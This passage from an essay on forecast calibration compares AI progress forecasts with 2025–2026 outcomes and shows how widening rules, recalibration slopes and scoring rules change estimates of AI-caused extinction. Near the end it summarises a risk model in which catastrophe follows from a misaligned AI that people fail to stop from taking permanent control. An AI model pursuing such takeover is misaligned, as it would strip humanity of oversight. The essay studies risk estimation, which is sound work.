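| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.8 | 43.5% | 0.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 2.0 | 8.6% | 1.4 |
| Average | 9.7% | 1.4 | 24.6% | 0.7 |

In all four cases, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But none of the errors is enormous. The experts' typical error (the root mean square of x) is 0.9, which on its own would call for no widening, and the superforecasters' is 1.5.

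A survey by the website AI Digest asked 421 people, around the end of 2024, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared their median answers with the outcomes:

| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
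| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the main national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The medians did fairly well on the tests, partly because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best FrontierMath score sharply, to 24%, by the time some people answered. Respondents underestimated revenue the most, and the survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of that error. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure, the fastest growth many respondents assumed, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

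Unusually, half of these respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so their results are weak evidence about forecasters who expected slower change. The comparison also uses only medians. Without the respondents' ranges, an analyst can check whether the forecasts tended to miss in one direction but cannot estimate u.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, asks experts and about 60 superforecasters new questions every month. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% almost at once. The forecast was clearly too low, though the test had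 only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

Forecasts of AI time horizons became outdated almost as quickly. A model's time horizon, as measured by the evaluator METR, is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. When a new survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. By October, a forecast of six hours by the end of the year looked on track, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

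Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Todd reports that it reached 94% in September 2026. Todd also scored forecasts from several other groups and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 in the 2025 survey, then published forecasts for 2026 in January. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her forecast of time horizons already looked clearly too low. Her good result in 2025 did not keep her from underestimating the faster progress of 2026, so it is risky to base a widening factor on a single year's errors.

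### Mathematics, and what counts as an outcome

The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. AI researchers had been more doubtful. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, in which the median date for AI to solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054.

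In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

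The panel's question may nevertheless resolve to "no" for 2027. It requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before accepting it. He therefore gave "yes" a 2% chance for 2027 and a 40% chance for 2030. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the prizes were still unclaimed in early December.

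If the forecast is resolved by the two-year rule, Mayland's 2% will earn an almost perfect score, which he deserves because he read the rules. But anyone who took it as the chance that AI would be able to solve such a problem by 2027 was badly misled. An analyst building an error record has to decide whether to use the official resolution, to judge the forecaster's skill, or the date of the proof, to judge how well people foresaw what AI could do.

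Counting the date of the proof introduces the same bias towards early results as the Olympiad question. The FrontierMath and Millennium Prize forecasts can already be scored because AI progressed faster than they predicted, whereas forecasts that predicted too much progress by 2030 cannot be scored as wrong until then. Questions about a fixed date that has passed, such as those in the 2025 survey, avoid this bias, and the tendency to underestimate progress is weaker on those questions.

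Some forecasts have already proved too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a rapid rise to superintelligence. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%.

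Forecasts of human-level AI can't yet be checked against outcomes, but revisions to them give a minimum size for their errors. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Those medians are 13 years apart, so whatever the true date, at least one of them is wrong by six and a half years or more.

### Errors that mostly lean one way

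The tournament's four errors on AI progress are all in the same direction, so widening the ranges equally on both sides would be a poor correction. The superforecasters' errors average 1.4 standard deviations and vary around that average by only 0.4. Shifting their forecasts towards faster progress by 1.4 standard deviations would remove nearly all of the error. Multiplying the width by 1.5 would put half of the added width on the slow side, where none of the four results fell.

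The small variation does not justify narrower ranges after the shift. Because the four results share a cause, they are closer to one error of 1.4 standard deviations than to four separate errors. If the superforecasters' ranges had been right, a surprise at least that large on the fast side would still have had about an 8% chance. The shift needs support from other years, and the 2021 contest and the 2025 and 2026 panel forecasts provide some. A forecast still needs widening after the shift because nobody knows the size or direction of the next shared surprise.

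The lean also does not extend to technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Applying a shift taken from the AI questions to these carbon capture forecasts would have made them worse.

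Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. In spring 2026, panel members again rated the impact they expected from AI by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Superforecasters had raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 over nine months, and experts had raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. Applying the full 2022 shift to a 2026 forecast would therefore correct part of the same error twice.

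### Underrating capability is not underrating catastrophe

AI that improves faster than expected does not necessarily cause more harm than expected. If a catastrophe requires highly capable AI, its probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable AI) · P(catastrophe | capable AI)

The record of AI progress is direct evidence only about the first part, and how much it matters depends on the forecast's end date. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Even if forecasters had underrated progress so badly that such a system was certain, the first part would rise only from 80% to 100%, which would raise an estimate of 8% for a catastrophe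 by 2100 to 10%.

The correction can be much larger for an earlier date. The same experts gave such a system a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives at all, or about 20% overall. If arrival by then were certain, that probability would be five times as high, and an estimate of a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2039 would become 5%. These are upper limits if the chance of catastrophe given arrival stays the same, and it may not. Faster progress could leave less time to make AI safe, or it could bring better tools for doing so. A catastrophe might also come from a less capable system, such as one that helps someone make a biological weapon.

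Evidence about the second part is thin. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds that they were right. The most relevant questions in the 2025 survey were whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. If the three outcomes were independent, these forecasts imply about a 12% chance of that happening, so the result is weak evidence that people underrate risk. The ratings also describe what a model could help someone do, not how much harm anyone has done with it.

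An analyst who raises a catastrophe estimate by the full error in AI test scores assumes, without evidence from any of these records, that the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to the scores.

### Accuracy in the short run and views on long-run risk

If the most accurate short-term forecasters agreed about long-term risk, an analyst could give their estimates more weight and perhaps not need to borrow an error record. The tournament's organisers looked for such a pattern by dividing participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and comparing the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

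With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this test could easily have missed a weak link. The 38 questions also covered topics from bioweapons to renewable energy, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judging AI. Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, even though the experts did much better on the four AI measures.

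The 2025 survey, which was mainly about AI, gave a similar result. Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts for 2025 were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether those scores show progress toward human-level AI.

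More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and some will separate the groups more sharply. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Until those questions resolve, a forecaster's record of predicting AI test results is a poor reason to prefer or dismiss their estimate of catastrophe.

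### When the records disagree

The simplest approach is to calculate the correction separately for each plausible record and publish all the results. For a catastrophe estimate, that means publishing at least the uncorrected figure and the results with u = 1 and u = 3. Readers can then see how much the estimate depends on the choice of record. If a decision would be the same in all three cases, there is no need to settle which record is best.

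Someone who needs a single figure can mix the records with stated weights. The analyst averages the chances of an error beyond each size, not the inflation factors:

S(x) = w · S₁(x) + (1 − w) · S₃(x)

Here S₁ and S₃ are the chances with u = 1 and u = 3, and w is the weight on the physical record. Suppose the analyst thinks a new estimate has a four in five chance of being as reliable as a physical measurement and a one in five chance of being only as reliable as a population projection. The inflation factor is then about 2.5 for a 95% range and 3.3 for a 99% range. Averaging the two records' factors instead would give 2.4 and 2.8, so the 99% range would be too narrow.

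The worse record accounts for most of the far tail even when its weight is small. In this example, about nine-tenths of the outcomes outside the 99% range come from the one-in-five chance that u is 3. Most of the argument should therefore be about how much weight to give the worst plausible record, and the analyst should fix that weight before seeing how it affects the answer.

Mixing error records works badly when they imply opposite corrections. The NATO officials' quick judgements imply that small probabilities should be raised towards 50%, while most long-range prices on Kalshi imply that they should be lowered further. A weighted average of the recalibration slopes could equal exactly 1, which would imply no correction even though each record supports a large one. In that case, the analyst should publish both results.

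Some of the disagreement disappears if the forecaster shows how they built the estimate. An estimate that combines a date for highly capable AI with a chance of disaster afterwards can use a different record for each part. The record of AI progress is a reasonable basis for shifting the date and widening the range around it. For the chance of disaster, the analyst still has to borrow a record from physics, projections or safety analyses, and should say which.

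## How far the rules move estimates of AI catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Widening a range around a median of about 0.4% can raise its mean to 1.3% with u = 1, or to 6.6% with u = 3. The size of the correction depends on the forecaster's range, which is seldom published, and on what the original figure represented.

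### The questions behind the figures

Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the tournament defined "extinction" as a human population below 5,000 and "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a different question in 2023, which covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and had no end date. The newest expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these figures separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

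| Who answered | Year | Event caused by AI | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 2022 | over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | no date | 5% |
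| Expert panel, if progress is slow | 2026 | over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | 2026 | over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |

In 2022, the medians for catastrophe were four to six times as high as those for extinction. An expert on the 2026 panel who thought both scenarios possible would presumably give an overall figure between 2% and 10%. That is below the 2022 figure of 12%, but the groups differ. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk.

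Some recent figures look much higher because they refer to a much less severe event. *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* describes a late-2025 study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A million deaths could count as catastrophic in that study, far fewer than the about 800 million people who make up 10% of humanity.

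A forecast's time horizon is also easy to misstate. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes this and objects that no data support such figures, but then restates it as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. That shortens the period from ten years to about four. The original statement gives only a lower limit, so there is no range to widen.

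The format in which people state a probability can change an estimate more than any widening rule. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, rather than percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had thought about the questions for months. Still, an inflation factor assumes that the stated number expresses what the person believes, and one of the public's two sets of answers must have been badly wrong.

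### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

The tournament's confidence intervals measure how precisely the sample estimates the group's median, so they are not suitable ranges for an analyst to widen. For the total risk of extinction, the superforecasters' upper limit was only about twice the lower one. Recruiting more superforecasters would narrow the interval, even if each of them remained just as unsure.

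Estimates differ far more between people than they do when the rules are applied. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed it at length but hardly converged. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Averaging the two medians gives about 10%, which doesn't represent either group's view.

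*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament also changed few minds. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. If 0.12% and 20% come from two different ways of thinking about AI, each person may be fairly sure of their own figure, and the gap between the figures does not measure either person's uncertainty.

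A few individuals do give ranges. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites 10 to 25% for a catastrophic outcome from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Neither range comes with a claimed chance of containing the true value. If Hinton's were a 90% range, it would become 7 to 26% with u = 1 and 3 to 44% with u = 3. Hinton has said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", so u = 1 is hard to defend.

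### Widening an estimate of 0.4%

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' figure, with a 90% range from 0.1 to 1.6%. The range is invented for illustration. It allows the odds to be wrong by a factor of 4 either way. With Shlyakhter's inflation factors of 1.9 for u = 1 and 3.8 for u = 3, that factor becomes

4^1.9 ≈ 14 and 4^3.8 ≈ 194

The means below assume that the log-odds follow a normal distribution.

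| Width | 90% range | Median | Mean | Chance that the risk is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.1 to 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.57% | 14% |
| u = 1 | 0.03 to 5.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 28% |
| u = 3 | 0.002 to 44% | 0.4% | 6.6% | 39% |

With u = 3, about 85% of the mean comes from the 15% of cases in which the risk is above 10%. The shape of the curve makes little difference in this example. Shlyakhter's curve for the log-odds, used instead of a widened normal curve, gives means of about 1.4% and 6%.

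The width of the stated range matters much more. If the odds could be wrong by only a factor of 2, the mean with u = 3 would be 1.3%, the same as for a factor of 4 with u = 1. If they could be wrong by a factor of 10, the mean would be 1.0% before any correction. Someone who publishes "0.4%" without a range therefore leaves out the number that most affects the correction.

The calculation also treats 0.4% as a median, but the forecaster may have meant it as a mean. A range of the same relative width with a mean of 0.4% has a median of about 0.28%. Widening it around that median raises the mean to 0.93% with u = 1 or 5.5% with u = 3. If the forecaster was right about the mean and wrong only about the spread, the mean should stay at 0.4%, and the median would fall to 0.12% with u = 1 or 0.005% with u = 3. The same inflation factor can therefore make the forecaster's typical case look 80 times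 safer or the overall risk 17 times higher, depending on whether the analyst holds the mean or the median fixed.

### The same corrections at 3%

Dividing and multiplying the odds by 4 gives a range of 0.8% to 11% around the AI experts' estimate of 3%. The range widens to 0.2% to 30% with u = 1 and to 0.02% to 86% with u = 3. The last range excludes very little, and the mean of its distribution is 17%.

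The other corrections need no range. The table below uses recalibration slopes of 0.7 and 0.5. It also allows for a flawed argument, assuming that the reasoning behind the estimate has a 10% chance of being wrong and that the risk is 5% if it is. For an estimate of 0.4%, this allowance gives

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.86%

The last column compares the corrected 0.4% with a hypothetical tolerance limit of 1%, like one a regulator might set for the overall chance of catastrophe.

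| Correction | Applied to 0.4% | Applied to 3% | Does 0.4% end up above 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 3% | no |
| Mean of the stated range | 0.57% | 4.1% | no |
| Mean with u = 1 | 1.3% | 7.3% | yes |
| Mean with u = 3 | 6.6% | 17% | yes |
| Slope of 0.7 | 2.1% | 8.1% | yes |
| Slope of 0.5 | 6.0% | 15% | yes |
| Possible flaw in the argument | 0.86% | 3.2% | no |

The 3% estimate is already above the 1% limit, so none of these corrections would change the regulator's decision. For the 0.4% estimate, the decision depends on details that the analyst can't settle from the forecast. Multiplying the width by about 1.65 would raise the mean to 1%. Shlyakhter's particle measurements imply a larger factor, but Henrion and Fischhoff's imply about 1.3, which would leave the mean near 0.7%. Allowing for a flaw would raise the estimate to the limit if the risk in the flawed case were 6.4%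 instead of 5%.

Anyone setting a limit also has to say which number it applies to. The upper end of the forecaster's range was 1.6%, already over 1%, before any widening, while the median stays at 0.4% however wide the range becomes.

The evidence for the slopes in the table is weak, even though their effects look decisive. A slope of about 0.7 matches Kalshi's weather contracts in their last hour, but most of the exchange's long-range prices had slopes between 1.2 and 1.74, which would lower an estimate of 0.4% to between 0.13% and 0.007%. Even a slope of 0.5 would lower the estimate, to 0.2%, if the analyst pulled it towards a base rate of 0.1% instead of 50%.

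A slope also shrinks disagreements, even if neither group has learned anything. With a slope of 0.5, the sceptics' 0.12% becomes 3.3% and the concerned group's 20% becomes 33%, so the higher figure goes from 167 times the lower one to ten times.

### Why low estimates move most

The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Applying three of the corrections to it, with the same factor of 4 in the odds, shows how strongly they depend on the starting figure:

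| Stated probability | Mean with u = 3 | Slope of 0.5 | Possible flaw in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 140 times higher | 1,000 times higher | 5,000 times higher |
| 0.4% | 17 times higher | 15 times higher | 2 times higher |
| 3% | 6 times higher | 5 times higher | 7% higher |

Widening multiplies the mean of a small probability by less when the median is higher, because the upper part of the range reaches the 100% limit sooner. Without that limit, it would multiply the mean of every small probability by about the same amount. A slope of 0.5 takes the square root of the odds, which raises odds of one in a million a thousandfold and odds of one in 100 tenfold. The allowance for a flaw adds about half a percentage point to any small estimate.

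An analyst should be cautious about the last column, because the 5% risk in the flawed case was chosen with 2100 in mind. That figure is far too high for 2030 unless there is a credible way for AI to cause extinction within a few years. An analyst who uses the same allowance for every horizon will get almost the same answer for every low estimate.

Both corrections lower estimates above 50%. If a forecaster gives 80%, with the odds uncertain by a factor of 4, widening the range with u = 3 would give a mean of 65%, and a slope of 0.5 would give 67%. The highest estimate that Axios reports is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The same corrections reduce it to 99.3% and 99.0% respectively, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 100. An estimate of exactly 50% would keep its mean, but its range with u = 3 would run from 0.5% to 99.5%.

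### Faster progress and better forecasters

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, and correcting for that means shifting their estimates more than widening the ranges. The 2022 tournament offers a rough way to estimate the size of that shift. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

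The 2026 panel's medians were also five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress. By 2030 the difference was larger, with medians of 0.08% for slow progress and 1% for rapid progress. Replacing a forecast with its rapid-progress version can therefore change the estimate as much as widening it with a u between 1 and 3. Doing both may count the same uncertainty twice if much of the forecaster's range came from not knowing when powerful AI would arrive.

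Other evidence from the tournament supports lower estimates. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, because nobody could check the outcomes in time. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%. Starting from 0.088% instead of 0.38% would offset much of the increase from widening. But the expert group had only five members, and skill at predicting other people's opinions may not carry over to events in 2100. Superforecasters also had an advantage because they were especially good at predicting one another's answers, and they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

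### When uncertainty lowers the typical risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay by Bates (forum name Froolow), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Bates argues that taking uncertainty seriously makes a low risk of AI catastrophe more likely. The essay uses a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six steps, including strong incentives to build powerful AI, failure to align it with human aims, and failure to stop it from taking control.

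Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, who gave a probability for each of the six steps, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The average for each step ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying the six averages gives a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying one randomly chosen answer per step. About half gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of at least 50%. The essay's headline figure is 1.6%.

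A two-step example shows why the typical result is so low. Suppose half of the respondents give each step a 10% chance and the other half give it 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. Picking an answer at random for each step separately and multiplying the two gives 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 81% a quarter of the time. The typical result is 9%, because one low answer is enough to make the product low. But the mean of the four equally likely results is still 25%.

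The same is true for six steps. If the simulation picks each answer independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages, apart from random variation. Uncertainty about the steps therefore lowers the typical risk without lowering the mean.

According to a comment under the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, the simulations had a mean of 9.65%. The drop from 18.7% to 9.65% probably comes from how Bates averaged the survey answers. The essay converts probabilities to odds, and the geometric mean of odds is higher than an ordinary average when most answers are high. The further drop to 1.6% comes from summarising the simulations by their geometric mean of odds, which is the average log-odds converted back to a probability.

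The commenter, who worked at the foundation connected with the contest's sponsor, objected that a fair bet requires the ordinary mean. Suppose the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which would make the same bet appear to lose $11 on average. Bates replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to combine forecasts from different people, and that no single number can replace the whole distribution.

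The commenter is right when the decision is whether to accept the risk. The result is above the 1% limit by either summary, although a third of the simulations fall below it. Anyone who read only that most simulated risks were low would miss the few very dangerous cases that account for most of the mean.

The simulations may also understate the mean because they mix answers from different people. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to stop. In the two-step example, if the same people gave the low answers to both steps, half the results would be 1% and half 81%, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related point about models in which several layers of protection guard humanity against disaster. He argues that for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relations between the layers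 make the probability of doom higher than it first appears.

Bates's figures also can't be compared directly with the tournament's, because they assume that artificial general intelligence exists, have no end date and include a permanent loss of human control. The essay is more useful for showing where the uncertainty lies. Of the steps leading to an AI that nobody can control, the one that best separated the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones was whether a misbehaving AI would grow powerful enough to take control from humanity permanently. Respondents as a whole gave this an average chance of 57%, while those who considered themselves experts gave it 76%. Bates concludes that funders should support more research on whether people could stop such an AI, and less on refining the overall estimate.

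## What widening does to the information in a range

Widening with u = 3 turned an invented range of 0.1% to 1.6% for the chance that AI causes human extinction into 0.002% to 44%. Almost any opinion about that risk fits inside the new range, so it gives a reader little to act on. The main objection to widening every range by default is that anyone can reach 90% coverage by giving enormous ranges. Testing this objection requires measuring the harm done by extra width as well as by misses.

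### Sharpness

A narrower range is sharper, whatever the outcome. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. For 90% ranges, that means using the narrowest ranges that contain 90% of outcomes.

They illustrate this with two imaginary weather forecasters. The state of the atmosphere sets an expected value that varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1, and each day's outcome scatters around that value with another standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster knows the day's expected value and gives a 90% range 3.3 units wide. The other knows only the long-run climate and gives the same range every day, 4.7 units wide. Both have 90% coverage, and a standard calibration check on 10,000 simulated days could not distinguish the two, but only the ideal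 forecaster helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella today.

Ranges can also have good coverage overall even when every forecast is wrong. In an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, a chief forecaster randomly assigns each day's forecast to one of three students. One centers the forecast half a standard deviation too high, another centers it half a standard deviation too low, and the third centers it correctly but overstates the standard deviation by 30%. Together, their 90% ranges contain about 89% of outcomes. An inflation factor can produce the same effect when ranges that are too wide make up for others that are too narrow or in the wrong place.

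Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecasts are the best. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) confirms this for a strict kind of calibration, in which outcomes follow each forecast distribution whenever the forecaster issues it. Among such forecasts, the sharpest has the lowest expected penalty.

People can game a score that rewards only coverage. Mandelkern's co-author points out in the comments under their essay that someone asked for ten 90% ranges can make nine of them run from zero to infinity and the tenth absurdly narrow. Nine of the ranges will then contain the true value, which matches the stated 90%, but none of the ten will be useful.

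### A price for width and a price for missing

The interval score avoids this by charging for both faults. For a 90% range from L to U, it is

score = (U − L) + 20 · (distance from the range to the true value, if it lies outside)

and lower is better. The 20 is 2 divided by the claimed chance of a miss, 0.1. A 95% range would use 40 and a 50% range 4.

The construction firm's stated 90% range for its next project is 84 to 116 million. Widening it by a factor of 1.8 gives 70 to 130 million. If the project costs 105 million, the stated range scores 33 and the widened one 60, so widening made the score worse. If it costs 125 million, the stated range scores 204, because the miss of about 8.5 million adds 171, while the widened range still scores 60.

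An expert who wants the lowest expected score should give the true 90% range. Suppose a range extends a distance h to each side of the estimate, and S(h) is the chance that the truth lies further than h from the estimate. Moving both limits outwards by a small amount d always adds 2d to the score. It also subtracts 20d if the truth lies outside the range, so the expected reduction is 20d · S(h). Widening therefore lowers the expected score while S(h) is above 10% and raises it once S(h) is below 10%.

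Shlyakhter's shortcut for the tail, S(x) = e^(−x/c) with c = 0.7u + 0.6, turns the expected score into

2h + 20c · e^(−h/c)

with all distances in stated standard deviations. The best half-width is 2.99 for u = 1 and 6.22 for u = 3, compared with 1.645 for the range as stated. The table also includes the case in which the stated standard deviations are right and errors are normal.

| What is true | Not widened (1.645) | Widened for u = 1 (2.99) | Widened for u = 3 (6.22) |
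|---|---|---|---|
| Stated standard deviations are right | 4.1 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| u = 1 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| u = 3 | 32.7 | 23.8 | 17.8 |

The objection is right that widening by a large factor does harm when it isn't warranted. If the expert is as reliable as a physicist, widening for u = 3 is worse than leaving the range alone, and if the stated standard deviation was correct, it triples the score. But failing to widen can add more to the score. If u is 3, the unwidened range scores almost twice as much as the correctly widened one, and even widening for u = 1 removes more than half of the excess.

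An analyst who is unsure which record applies can use the table to choose a range. If u must be either 1 or 3, the wide range scores better than the unwidened one when the chance that u = 3 is above about 12%, and better than the moderately widened one when that chance is above about 40%. If the two values are equally likely, the best half-width is about 4.7 standard deviations, with an expected score of 14.5.

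A wide range may also seem useless because the user asked for the wrong claimed chance. Someone who would accept more misses for a narrower range wants a 50% range, for which the penalty per unit of a miss is 4 instead of 20. With u = 3, a correct 50% range extends about 1.9 standard deviations to each side, only slightly farther than the expert's original 90% range. The analyst could therefore publish nearly the same limits and correctly label them a 50% range.

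A similar asymmetry applies to a single probability, which has no width. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. In the last section, widening for u = 3 raised the mean of an estimate from about 0.4% to 6.6%. If the true chance is 0.4%, stating 6.6% adds 0.05 to the expected penalty. If the true chance is 6.6%, stating 0.4% adds 0.13. These figures help only if there is reason to think one of the two probabilities is close to the truth, since a single event cannot show which is closer.

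### What survives a uniform factor

Multiplying every range by the same number doesn't change the estimates or the ratios between the widths. If an expert's range for the cost of a tunnel is four times as wide as the one for an office block, the widened ranges still show how much less certain the tunnel's cost is. A reader who knows the factor can also recover the original ranges, which is why Shlyakhter wanted analysts to state it.

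But widening can change the order of the upper limits. Suppose one project is estimated at 100 million with a standard deviation of 10 million, and another at 115 million with a standard deviation of 4 million. Their 90% ranges end at 116 and 122 million. Multiplying both standard deviations by 3.8 moves those limits to about 163 and 140 million, so a funder who ranks projects by their worst plausible cost would reverse the ranking. That may well be the right response to less reliable uncertainty estimates, but the funder should know that the factor caused the reversal.

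Widening also makes a range less useful for choosing between tolerance limits. A range of 0.002 to 44% contains limits of 0.01%, 1% and 10%, so its endpoints give a regulator no basis for preferring one. The distribution behind the range is still useful because it gives the chance that the risk exceeds each limit, which in this example is about 88%, 39% and 15%, respectively.

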